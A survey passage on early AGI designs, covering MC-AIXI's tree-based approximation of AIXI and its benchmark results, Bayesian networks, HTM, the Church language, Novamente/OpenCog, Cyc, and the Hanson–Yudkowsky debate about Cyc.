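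### Replacing all programs with trees

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI to act in an unknown environment, as AIXI does, and first released the work in September 2009. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gave a shorter account, and the full 2011 paper improved the part that makes predictions. The design keeps AIXI's division into learning and planning but replaces both calculations with ones that a workstation can do.

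AIXI learns by averaging the predictions of all programs, whereas MC-AIXI averages only those of "prediction suffix trees" up to a chosen depth. It computes this average with context-tree weighting, a method from data compression. A suffix tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the last few bits. In one example, if the last bit was 1, the next bit has a 10 percent chance of being 1. If the last bit was 0, the chance depends on the bit before it, and is 30 percent if that bit was 1 and 50 percent if it was 0.

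Each tree learns its percentages by counting. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated chance of a 1 is (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1). After one zero and three ones, this gives 3.5 / 5, or 70 percent. A tree's prior is 2^−Γ, where Γ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape. The tree in the example takes 5 bits when the maximum depth is three, so its prior is 1/32. As in Solomonoff induction, simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

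There are 458,330 possible tree shapes that look back at most five bits, and MC-AIXI looked back as far as 96 bits. No computer could list all the trees of that depth. Context-tree weighting avoids listing them by building one large tree that contains all the others, and calculating a weighted probability at each branching point:

P(point) = ½ × P(data if the tree stops here) + ½ × P(branch 0) × P(branch 1)

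The two halves correspond to stopping and to looking back one more bit. Applying this formula from the ends of the branches upwards gives exactly the same result as averaging over every tree separately. Each new bit affects only the points along one path, so a tree of depth 96 needs about 96 updates per bit.

Veness and colleagues adapted the method to an agent by including its actions in the history without predicting them. They also used a separate tree for each bit of a percept. The result is a true Bayesian average, but over a much smaller set of hypotheses than AIXI's. In the test problem called Tiger, for example, one turn takes 11 bits, so a tree of depth 96 can base its prediction on fewer than nine turns. A program in AIXI's mixture could use events from thousands of turns earlier.

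### Planning by sampling

AIXI plans by examining every possible future. MC-AIXI instead samples futures from its learned model, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search that had recently done well in computer Go. It builds a tree of possible actions and percepts by repeating four stages:

1. Starting from the present, follow promising actions through the tree, drawing each percept at random from the model, until reaching a future that the tree does not yet contain.
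2. Add that future to the tree.
3. Continue from there with random actions until a fixed number of steps ahead, and add up the reward.
4. Use the total to update the average reward of every action along the path.

The search judges how promising each action is by scaling its average reward to lie between 0 and 1, then adding a bonus of C × √(log N / n). Here N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, and C is a constant. With C set to 1 and 100 visits, an action tried 80 times gets a bonus of 0.24 and one tried 20 times gets 0.48. The search therefore concentrates on actions that have done well but occasionally returns to the others. It can stop at any time and give its best answer so far, and with unlimited time its estimates approach those of exact planning.

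The design keeps some of the theory's guarantees. If the next percept depends in a fixed way on a limited stretch of recent history, and the trees are deep enough to cover it, the average prediction error falls to zero. If the agent also cannot make an irreversible mistake, Veness and colleagues argue that its average reward can approach the best possible. They admit that this part of the argument is not completely rigorous. The condition about mistakes excludes environments like Hutter's heaven and hell.

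### Eight small problems and Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on eight small problems without telling it the rules. They compared it with two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree divides past experience into situations and uses a statistical test to decide when to split a situation in two. Active-LZ predicts with a method based on Lempel-Ziv data compression. Each agent first explored a problem to learn a model. The researchers then switched off exploration and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 turns.

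MC-AIXI matched or beat both U-Tree and Active-LZ on all eight problems. U-Tree did well on most of them but became too slow for long runs. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not handle noughts and crosses in a reasonable time because it had to list every possible percept on each turn. Veness and colleagues wrote their own versions of both algorithms. U-Tree had no public reference program, so they had to make many design choices for it, and the comparison depends partly on those choices.

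In Tiger, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 percent of the time. After the agent hears the tiger once, opening the opposite door has an expected reward of −6.5, so the agent should listen again. If the second result agrees with the first, the chance that the tiger is behind the indicated door rises to 97 percent, and the expected reward of opening the opposite door rises to about 6.7. MC-AIXI had to learn all this from experience. It played almost optimally after 25,000 turns, given about 10.6 seconds of search for each action.

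The table shows how many turns of experience and how much search time MC-AIXI needed for optimal or nearly optimal play. The last two columns compare its tree search with a simpler planner that used the same learned model. This planner tries each possible first action, follows it with random actions, and picks the one with the best average result.

| Problem | Turns of experience | Search per action | Average reward per turn, tree search | Average reward per turn, one-step rollouts |
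|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
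| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent starts in a chair. It can hear the tiger only while seated but must stand up before it can open a door, so a good plan takes several steps in the right order, and random actions rarely produce one. The simpler planner scored −0.97, close to what an agent would get by listening forever. On most of the other problems the two planners scored about the same. Veness and colleagues attributed this to their modest choice of problems, where an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

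The table also shows how slowly MC-AIXI learned. It needed half a million turns of noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, and five million turns of a game played with three cards. It started without knowing what a board or a card is, so it had to learn every regularity from strings of bits.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent did not know the layout of the maze. Each turn, it received 16 bits indicating adjacent walls, visible ghosts, food in sight or within smelling distance, and whether a power pill was active. Its score improved with more experience, up to about 250,000 turns, and with more search per action. Veness and colleagues reported no scores for U-Tree or Active-LZ on this problem, and nobody knew the best possible score.

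After watching the agent play, they concluded that it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. The published rules give no points for catching ghosts, so the agent may have had little reason to chase them. It could also look back fewer than four turns, because each turn took up 26 bits and its tree had a depth of 96.

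Veness and colleagues stated two main limitations of MC-AIXI. The first is that it does badly when a suffix tree of limited depth cannot predict its environment well, and they called it unrealistic to expect this version to cope with real images or audio. The second is in how it explores. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to be worth getting, but judging this requires planning much further ahead than was computationally feasible for MC-AIXI, which looked only four steps ahead in Pac-Man.

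The researchers therefore added a heuristic that made the agent act at random with a probability that fell over time. In Pac-Man, this probability began at nearly 100 percent and was still about 37 percent after 100,000 turns. MC-AIXI showed that AIXI could guide the design of a working agent, but the agent lacked AIXI's universality and needed a heuristic for exploration, which AIXI handles by definition.

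### Bayesian networks

A suffix tree knows nothing about causes. A Bayesian network represents them directly, as a diagram with an arrow from each fact to the facts that depend on it. Suppose rain and a garden sprinkler can each make the grass wet. The network has arrows from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet grass", and the probability of any combination is a product of three terms:

P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet given rain and sprinkler)

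The network needs only slightly fewer probabilities for three facts, but far fewer for many. If each of 30 facts depends on at most three others, the network needs at most 240 probabilities instead of more than a billion.

Suppose it rains on 20 days in 100, the sprinkler runs on 30 percent of days regardless of the weather, and either one always wets the grass. The grass is wet on 44 days in 100, and it rains on 20 of those, so wet grass raises the probability of rain from 20 to 45 percent. If someone then finds that the sprinkler was on, the probability falls back to 20 percent, because the sprinkler accounts for the wet grass. This pattern, called explaining away, is hard to reproduce with separate if-then rules, because a rule that infers rain from wet grass applies regardless of what else is known.

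Judea Pearl's belief propagation does these calculations by passing messages along the arrows in both directions. For each fact, the algorithm combines the messages from its neighbours, updates its probability and passes on the result. This is fast and exact when only one route connects any two facts. With several routes, the same evidence can arrive by different routes and be counted twice. Exact methods then have to consider combinations of facts, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

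Somebody also has to supply the network or learn it from data, which Pennachin and Goertzel pointed out is difficult. Numenta addressed this by fixing the overall shape of the network in advance and letting each part learn its own contents. Church instead let programmers describe almost any model they could write as a program.

### Hierarchical temporal memory

The company Numenta based its system, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), on a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Jeff Hawkins had proposed in his book *On Intelligence* that the neocortex recognises things by storing sequences in a hierarchy. His colleague Dileep George put the idea into Bayesian form. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, George and Hawkins (2009) described HTM and matched its calculations to the known anatomy of the brain.

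An HTM network is a tree of identical nodes. In a network for vision, the lowest nodes each receive a small patch of the image, and higher nodes cover larger areas and longer periods. To learn, a node first stores "coincidence patterns", which record what its child nodes detect at the same time. It then groups patterns that tend to follow one another into Markov chains, in which the probability of the next pattern depends on the current one. When an object moves across the image, its successive appearances can fall into the same chain, which helps the network recognise the object in different positions.

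To recognise an input, the network uses a version of belief propagation extended to sequences. Suppose a pattern requires a particular chain from each of two child nodes, and the children give those chains weights of 0.8 and 0.5. The parent multiplies these to give the pattern a weight of 0.4, combines that with the recent history to weight its own chains, and passes those weights up. Parents also send messages down, so a belief about the whole object can help fill in a missing part. George and Hawkins simulated this with an illusion in which people see an edge that is not in the image.

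They reported that HTM networks had recognised objects in grey-scale images, identified speakers by voice and learned a model of recorded human movement. They also cited other groups that had used the method to retrieve images and analyse the security of power systems. These are all recognition or modelling tasks. The 2009 model left out motor action, so it did not explain how a system would choose what to do.

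The calculation took a lot of computation because each node had to keep a running value for every pairing of a pattern with a chain, and update these values at every time step. A node with 1,000 patterns and 100 chains could need 100,000 such values. Real data also contained too many patterns to store, so the researchers kept a random selection. This worked reasonably well over a wide range of selection sizes, but they had no good rule for choosing the best one. As with MC-AIXI's exploration, the system depended in practice on choices that probability theory did not settle.

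### Church

Church is a programming language for describing how data might have come about. It was first presented in 2008, and Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) set out its design in *Church*. A Church program can make random choices, such as flipping a weighted coin, so each run produces one possible state of the world. A command called "query" then computes the distribution of the program's results among only the runs that agree with the evidence.

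In the wet-grass example, a programmer writes one function that decides at random whether it rained on a given day, another that does the same for the sprinkler, and a third that works out whether the grass is wet. The programmer then queries whether it rained on day 2, given that the grass was wet that day. Another command fixes each random choice within a run, so the program doesn't give two different answers about the same day's weather.

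Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that a Bayesian network can represent this example more clearly, but the program is easier to extend. If the chance of rain is unknown, the programmer can make it random too, and observations from other days will then adjust it. Another small change lets the program sort days into types with different chances of rain, without the programmer specifying how many types there are.

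Goodman and colleagues used the same approach for planning. In their "red-light" game, a player tries to get past position 5 before the game ends at a random time, and moving on a red light risks being sent back to the start. The program simulated many plays of the game and inferred which first action was likely in those that earned the reward. It became less likely to move on a red light as it neared position 5, because it had more progress to lose, and even less likely once it had passed it. However, the method chose actions in proportion to their success instead of always taking the best one, so its behaviour remained fairly random.

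In principle, Church can also express something close to Solomonoff's theory. One program can generate other programs at random, and a query can select those whose output matches the data. But such a query can be slow to answer. The simplest method runs the program repeatedly and discards every run that does not match the evidence. If the evidence is an exact sequence of 20 fair coin flips, only about one run in a million will match it, and each further flip doubles the average number of runs needed.

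Goodman and colleagues therefore also used an approximate method called Metropolis-Hastings. It starts with a run that fits the evidence, changes one random choice, recalculates whatever depends on that choice, and uses a rule to decide whether to keep the change. Over enough steps, it visits each possible explanation in proportion to its probability given the evidence. On the sprinkler problem, each sample took 30 steps. Larger problems may need far more, and finding a first run that fits the evidence can be difficult. Goodman and colleagues wrote that their implementation was not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning.

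*Venture* (2014), which introduced a successor to Church, described Church as making the most extreme trade-offs between what a language can express and how efficiently it runs. To address this, the new language let programmers write their own inference strategies for each problem. Probability theory still defined the correct answer, but finding it in a reasonable time depended on a person choosing a method that suited the problem.

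## How did Novamente and OpenCog combine many methods in one system?

A programmer using Church or Venture still had to pick a method that suited the problem. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin wanted a machine that would learn from experience which method to use, so they ran many methods at once on a single store of knowledge. Their designs, Novamente and its open-source successor OpenCog, used probability for reasoning and simulated evolution for learning procedures. A third method, loosely modelled on neural networks, determined which pieces of knowledge the system processed next.

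### From Webmind to Novamente

The designs grew out of Goertzel's psynet model, which describes a mind as a population of patterns that act on one another, create new patterns and compete for attention. His first attempt to program it, Antimagicians (1994), had very little built-in structure because he expected structure to emerge as the program ran. He and Pennachin report in *The Novamente Artificial Intelligence Engine* (2007) that this did not happen.

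Webmind, the system that Goertzel's first company built, started with far more structure. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) described about 100 types of node, which stood for things such as texts, concepts and trends, and a dozen types of link. Small programs called wanderers moved around the network, compared pairs of nodes and added links. Every node was also an active program, so even a medium-sized installation contained millions of programs sending one another messages. This design followed the theory closely, but it helped make the system too slow for anyone to teach.

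The team began Novamente in 2001 and separated its knowledge from its processes. Nodes and links became passive records, and a few hundred programs called MindAgents took turns working on them. Goertzel and Pennachin reported that the new system was about 1,000 times faster and 100 times more memory-efficient than the earlier design, in which millions of programs exchanged messages. These are the developers' own figures, but a large gain is plausible because exchanging so many messages wastes a lot of computing time.

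Goertzel and Pennachin also had to decide how closely to join the methods. In a loose design, each method runs in its own module and passes finished results to the others. In a tight design, all the methods work on the same data at the same time and can change one another's settings. They chose the tight design, which they thought was the only route to real AGI, although they admitted it was harder to build, test and tune. About two-thirds of Novamente came from existing narrow AI methods, which they adapted to share one format.

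OpenCog, partly funded by the Singularity Institute, made much of this work public in 2008. It retained the shared store and the main processes, and Goertzel kept revising the plan for a complete mind under the names CogPrime and PrimeAGI.

### One store for every method

The shared store is called the Atomspace, and its nodes and links are both called atoms. A node can stand for something perceived, a concept, a small program, a goal or an internal reading such as the amount of free memory. A link can join more than two atoms, and it can point to another link, which lets the system store statements about statements.

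In one of Goertzel and Pennachin's examples, a link records that New York is a megalopolis, and another records that living in New York makes a person more likely to be an immigrant. The inference process can draw conclusions from both. A third link records only that New York and immigration are associated. The inference process can't use this link as a premise, but can use it to decide where to look for one.

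Every atom has two sets of numbers, a truth value and an attention value. The truth value holds a probability and the amount of evidence behind it, so the system can distinguish a 75 percent estimate based on four cases from one based on 400. The attention value records how useful the atom has been and how much processing it should get.

Some knowledge is spread across a "map", a group of atoms that tend to become active together, such as the node for New York and the many nodes related to it. Programmers don't write maps into the system, and finding one while the system runs requires a search for patterns. The designers expected maps to hold much of the system's knowledge, including its model of itself, so part of the design still depended on the kind of emergence that had failed to appear in Antimagicians.

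The 2007 chapter lists seven existing thinking processes and nine more that the team planned. The existing ones included basic inference, clustering and concept formation. The planned ones included one for carrying out learned sequences of actions, and until it was added the system could analyse data but not act.

### Inference with PLN

Goertzel's group called its reasoning method Probabilistic Term Logic and later Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Its central rule is deduction, which estimates how likely an A is to be a C when the system knows only how A relates to B and how B relates to C:

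P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given B) + [1 − P(B given A)] × [P(C) − P(B) × P(C given B)] / [1 − P(B)]

Suppose an island has 1,000 animals, of which 200 are birds and 300 can fly, so P(B) is 0.2 and P(C) is 0.3. Ninety percent of the birds can fly. Some of the animals live at a pond, and 80 percent of those are birds. The system has no record of how many pond animals can fly.

The first half of the formula covers the pond's birds. They make up 0.8 of the pond animals, and 0.9 of them should fly, which gives 0.72. The second half covers the non-birds, which make up the other 0.2. The island has 180 flying birds, so its other 120 flying animals must be among its 800 non-birds, which means 15 percent of the island's non-birds fly. Applying that rate to the pond's non-birds adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the estimate is 0.75.

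This calculation assumes that the pond's birds are as likely to fly as other birds, and its non-birds as likely as other non-birds. This means C must be independent of A once the system knows whether B is true. If that holds, 0.75 is exactly right. But suppose the pond has 25 animals. If 20 are penguins, the only flightless birds on the island, and five are frogs, none of them can fly. If 20 are ducks and five are bats, all of them can. The four inputs are the same in both cases, so they are compatible with any answer from 0 to 100 percent.

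The formula is valid probability theory, but the system applies it whether or not its assumption holds, which makes it a heuristic. Dropping the assumption would be impractical because the system would need data on three concepts at a time instead of two, and 1,000 concepts form about 500,000 pairs but 166 million triples. Inputs from different sources can also contradict one another. If the system estimated that half of animals were birds but kept its estimates that 90 percent of birds and only 30 percent of all animals could fly, the formula would give non-birds a negative probability of flying.

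PLN has two other basic rules. Inversion is essentially Bayes' theorem, and turns the probability that a bird flies into the probability that a flying animal is a bird. Revision merges two estimates of the same thing by averaging them, weighted by the amount of evidence for each. If 10 cases suggest 0.8 and 30 cases suggest 0.6, the merged estimate is 0.65.

The system can combine deduction and inversion to perform weaker kinds of reasoning. From "IBM is a US company" and "IBM makes computers", it can guess that US companies make computers. It inverts the first statement to find what share of US companies IBM represents, then applies deduction. That share is tiny, so the answer stays close to the general rate at which companies make computers, which is appropriate because one company is weak evidence.

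Novamente also allowed circular reasoning, in which a conclusion feeds back into its own premises. Goertzel and Pennachin expected the truth values to settle into rough consistency. However, consistent beliefs can still be wrong, and a loop can count the same evidence more than once, as in the Bayesian networks with several routes between facts.

PLN took a long time to cover everything a working agent needs. Geisweiller and Yusuf's *Probabilistic Logic Networks for Temporal and Procedural Reasoning* was still adding formal definitions and rules for reasoning about time and action years after OpenCog started.

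### Evolving small programs

Novamente also needed procedures for acting, and it was designed to find them through simulated evolution. This process generates many small programs, scores each one on a task and builds new programs from the best. The simplest versions swap pieces at random, which often separates instructions that only work together. Goertzel and Pennachin instead adapted the Bayesian optimisation algorithm, which builds a probabilistic model of which features occur together in high-scoring programs and uses it to generate the next batch.

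Moshe Looks, a member of the team, developed this approach into MOSES, short for meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search. MOSES takes one promising program and rewrites it in a standard form, so that it does not waste trials on programs that look different but do the same thing. For example, "x and (x or y)" is equivalent to "x". It then lists small changes it could make to the program, uses a probabilistic model to search for good combinations of them, and takes the best results as new starting points. There are usually too many combinations to try, so the search depends heavily on the model.

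The 2007 chapter acknowledged that this kind of search works only for small programs. To get larger ones, the system would learn small programs that call other small programs, much as OOPS reused its earlier solutions. Goertzel and Pennachin thought that people solve big problems the same way and that no practical system could avoid it. The system must still find a good way to divide up a task, which may be the hardest part.

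### Dividing attention

With millions of atoms, the system cannot reason about all of them, so each process picks atoms in proportion to their importance. An atom with an importance of 60 is picked six times as often as one with an importance of 10.

In Novamente, an atom's importance fades over time unless something renews it. It rises when the importance of closely linked atoms rises, and it fades more slowly if processing the atom has recently been useful. A separate number, long-term importance, reflects how useful the atom has been over its whole history. It sets a minimum for ordinary importance and helps determine whether the atom stays in memory or goes to disk.

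Goertzel and Pennachin give an example in which one database records that money often flows from a bank to Luxembourg, and another that a Mr Jones keeps large sums at that bank. If an analyst asks about Jones, the importance of his node rises, and some of the increase spreads to the bank and then to Luxembourg. This makes the inference process more likely to combine the two facts and suggest that Jones may be sending money to Luxembourg. If the idea leads nowhere, the atoms lose importance and the system stops pursuing it.

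OpenCog allocates processing time and memory through a kind of economy. Atoms have short-term importance, which gets them processing time, and long-term importance, which keeps them in memory. They gain both by being useful, lose some as rent while they are at the centre of attention, and pass some to associated atoms. The total is limited, so a gain for one atom leaves less for the others.

This saves an enormous amount of computation, but it may miss the right material. A fact that has never been useful has low importance, even if a new problem requires it. The designers chose Novamente's formula through a mix of mathematics and trial and error.

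### Cognitive synergy

Each of these methods slows down drastically as problems grow. If every conclusion can combine with 10 other statements, there are 100,000 possible chains of five steps. The number of possible programs grows just as fast. Goertzel's answer was that when one process gets stuck, another can help it. He called this cognitive synergy.

The methods in this design could help one another in several ways. Clustering can group 100 similar items under one new concept, so that inference deals with one node instead of 100. PLN can estimate which programs are promising before the evolutionary process spends time running them. Evolution can find a pattern in raw data that supplies a missing premise for PLN. The attention system reduces the number of options each method has to consider.

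Much of the case for synergy consisted of descriptions of how it ought to work. In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel described an imaginary agent searching for eggs in a simulated world to show how the processes were meant to cooperate, and he labelled the exercise speculative. In *CogPrime* (2012), he offered what he called a qualitative argument that the finished system would reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a rich enough world.

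He later tried to make the idea mathematical. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines what it means for a process to be stuck, and defines synergy as processes helping each other get unstuck. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) summarises the condition as an inequality. Translating a problem into another method's terms, solving it there and translating the answer back must take less effort than continuing with the first method. If each translation takes 10 seconds and the second method takes 20, switching is worthwhile only if the first method would have needed more than 40 seconds.

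A definition like this specifies what to measure but does not show that a system meets the condition. Goertzel also acknowledged in 2017 that OpenCog's processes did not yet follow his scheme systematically, and he left a detailed account of synergy in the system to a future paper.

Some practical work combined pairs of methods. A 2015 paper by Goertzel and colleagues, cited in *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019), is about combining probabilistic logic with evolutionary pattern recognition to draw speculative scientific conclusions. Such work can show that two processes work together on a particular kind of problem. Testing the larger claim requires comparing how the whole system performs on varied tasks with and without one of its processes. It also requires accounting for the problems that combining methods causes, which had appeared in Webmind when its parts first ran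 together.

### Gene data, fetch and virtual pets

Novamente's customers paid for much simpler things than general intelligence. The early Novamente code analysed genetic data for Biomind, Goertzel and Pennachin's other company, and processed text for national security work. A 2008 profile, *Ben Goertzel*, lists the US Centers for Disease Control, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health and the defence firm Northrop Grumman among Novamente's past and current clients.

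The best-documented result comes from the genetic work, in which Novamente looked for rules connecting the activity of different genes. It found one involving five genes. When three of them were at fairly low levels, the other two, SWI5 and ACE2, both rose if SWI5 was high, but if SWI5 was extremely high, it fell while ACE2 rose. Goertzel and Pennachin claimed that Novamente was significantly more effective at this than standard statistics and machine learning, but they gave only sample rules, with no comparative scores. They conceded that their results so far were closer to data mining than to ambitious AGI.

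In an early 2007 talk, Goertzel (2007) said that work for the NIH and US Army intelligence had needed only fairly simple pattern mining and language analysis. Neither customer wanted to pay for a system that could understand itself. He estimated that the team had implemented about 40 percent of Novamente, which had been a spare-time project until three people began working on it full-time.

Those three were teaching a simulated humanoid in a three-dimensional world based on a video game engine. Goertzel and Pennachin believed that software alone could not produce an AGI, because the system had to learn from experience how to control its own reasoning. They expected people to type in well under 1 percent of its knowledge. The earlier plan for Webmind had been to teach it through a chat window, a collection of computer files and buttons for reward and punishment. In the new world, a teacher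 could play fetch with the agent, or hide an object to test whether it remembered that the object still existed. Goertzel described the software as buggy and the lessons as very simple.

The virtual pets were a commercial version of the same idea. Novamente's clients included the Electric Sheep Company, which made content for online virtual worlds. At the first AGI conference, in 2008, Goertzel's group described dogs in the virtual world Second Life that could learn tricks such as fetching. An owner demonstrated the trick and rewarded good attempts, while the software searched for a small program that reproduced the behaviour. In a later OpenCog demonstration, a pet answered simple questions.

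The pets showed that the software could control a body and learn from a person, which Webmind had never done. But such tricks involve few objects and possible actions, so a search through small programs can handle them without using much of the rest of the design. Success at them is weak evidence that the approach would work on harder problems.

Goertzel's forecasts had assumed much faster progress. In April 2001 he expected to finish the first version of Webmind within 18 to 24 months of getting funds. The Novamente chapter estimated one to two years to complete the programming, followed by a period of teaching. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from a conference that he now expected to reach a "positive Singularity", a beneficial transformation of the world by superhuman AI, within seven years, compared with the ten he had given in 2006. That forecast depended on a serious effort, and he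 could fairly reply that he never had the money for one. Even so, his earlier estimates for finishing the programming were badly wrong.

### Criticism from inside

Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's own programmers, assessed it in an online survey of the field, *AGI -- Artificial General Intelligence*. He wrote that OpenCog had "many warts and serious architectural failings", that it was poor for programming, and that people could assemble its parts into working systems only with considerable difficulty. But he also thought it did more things correctly than any other system he knew, and he praised the way it unified logic with probability.

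Goertzel conceded part of this criticism in 2017, when he admitted that the processes followed no common scheme. He planned to bring them under one by the end of 2018. The project later began a complete rewrite, OpenCog Hyperon, which suggests that its leaders had come to agree that repairing the old code was not enough.

Vepstas also pointed to two problems with probabilistic reasoning in general. Because nothing is definitely true or false, a system can rule out very little, and the number of possible inferences explodes. Uncertainty also builds up with each step, so after a few steps the answer may be too uncertain to rely on. PLN faces both problems, and its independence assumption adds another source of error at each deduction.

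The designers planned to control the explosion with the attention system and with learned procedures for choosing which inference steps to try in each kind of situation. Goertzel and Pennachin reported that complex inferences had turned out to need such procedures. But learning them was one of the hardest searches in the design, and that search was itself supposed to rely on inference. To break this circle, the designers planned to teach the system with problems easy enough to solve without good control, then gradually make them harder. In the published demonstrations, the system reached only the first of these lessons.

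## What did Cyc and the cognitive architectures contribute?

Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in Texas in 1984. Unlike Novamente's designers, he thought people would have to type in millions of statements before a machine could learn much by itself. The cognitive architectures Soar, LIDA and ACT-R were based instead on theories of how the human mind works. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes that is supposed to support all of a system's thinking.

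### Writing down common sense

Lenat wanted Cyc to contain the knowledge that writers leave out because readers already have it. His staff found it by examining ordinary sentences. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. A Cyc employee would generalise this to "animals have heads" and write it in CycL, the project's logical language. They would then add that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it.

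Cyc's staff used general rules to avoid writing many specific ones. Cyc had to know that no moose is a mouse, and writing a similar rule for every pair of 10,000 kinds of living thing would take tens of millions of rules. The staff instead gave Cyc the biological classification of species and a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Other statements restrict how people can use a term. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of the relation "biological mother", which applies only to animals, so Cyc rejects a claim that Julia gave birth to a prime number. The paper also shows how to encode Martin Luther's burning of a papal decree in 1520. Whoever encodes this has to distinguish the decree from the copy he burned, or Cyc will conclude that the decree itself no longer exists.

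To answer a question, Cyc looks for a chain of statements that leads to the answer. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. A logical prover assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Daughters are children and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people become happy when they see a loved one accomplish something significant. Happy people smile, which contradicts the assumption. The prover concludes that the person is smiling, and these steps serve as the explanation.

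Nearly all of these premises have exceptions. If a chain used six rules and each held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 74 percent of the time. Cyc deals with exceptions mainly by comparing arguments instead of calculating a probability. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too. But in the example, most residents of Vitoria speak Basque at home, and Cyc ranks the argument that Fred speaks Basque higher because it is more specific.

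Cyc assigns every statement to a context, called a microtheory, so that statements from different settings can contradict each other. For example, it can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and also answer that no Jedi exist in the real world. Contexts also keep statements short, since a statement in the context for 2023 doesn't have to repeat the year.

### A thousand shortcuts

CycL can express statements about beliefs, wishes and other statements, and a general theorem prover for such a language is extremely slow. Cyc's programmers therefore added special-purpose reasoners that each solve one kind of problem quickly. One stores facts about location in advance, so it can confirm in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another recognises quadratic equations and applies the formula. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the programmers showed its reasoning to human experts,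 asked how they avoided so many steps, and often built a new reasoner from the answer.

Cyc had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general prover remained as a last resort until about 2013, when the team noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off, and Lenat reported that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc therefore had a formal language but reasoned with a scruffy collection of shortcuts.

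### What the money bought

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) counted about a million hand-written axioms after 100 person-years of work. By 2006, Matuszek and colleagues counted 2.2 million assertions about more than 250,000 terms, after roughly 900 person-years. On these figures, output fell from about 10,000 statements per person-year before the first count to about 1,500 between the two counts. This measure is crude, because one good rule can replace thousands of specific statements and some of the labour went into programming. But it shows no sign that the work sped up, as it should have if Cyc had begun to learn for itself.

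Liu estimates in *Cyc* that the whole project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years. At that average rate, the work up to 2006 would have cost about $90 million.

Cyc's applications were much narrower than its knowledge base. CycSecure assessed risks in computer networks, and Digital Aristotle answered chemistry questions. Lenat's company, Cycorp, also released a free subset called OpenCyc and a larger version for researchers. Critics complained that OpenCyc had few rules explaining what its terms meant and that it contained contradictions. Matuszek and colleagues agreed that the first complaint had some merit, and said that contradictions were hard to avoid in such a large, mostly hand-built collection.

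Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that Cyc had soon moved away from pure AGI work and had no systematic programme for building an autonomous, creative mind, though they mentioned a new internal project, CognitiveCyc, meant to return it to that work. Lenat never gave up the larger aim, and in 2023 he was still proposing Cyc as part of a future general AI. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc was only then ready for practical use. Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence. Outsiders could not easily judge Cyc because most of it was proprietary. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Lenat's co-author Marcus called this secrecy its biggest problem from an academic point of view.

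### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on the blog *Overcoming Bias* that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. Yudkowsky much preferred Lenat's earlier program Eurisko, which could revise its own heuristics. The economist Robin Hanson answered with the post "I Heart Cyc". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints that post and the replies to it.

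Hanson pointed out that Lenat turned to Cyc because of what he learned from Eurisko. Lenat had concluded that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that researchers overrate architecture. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck to AI. Hanson found this plausible and thought that anyone who admired Eurisko should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. He added that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

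Yudkowsky replied that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count, but he thought it would contain no knowledge of the real world. It also lacked probabilistic reasoning, decision theory, perception and action. In another post the same day, he argued that people underestimate the brain's algorithms because they can't observe them. They notice the words, which he thought were useless without the algorithms.

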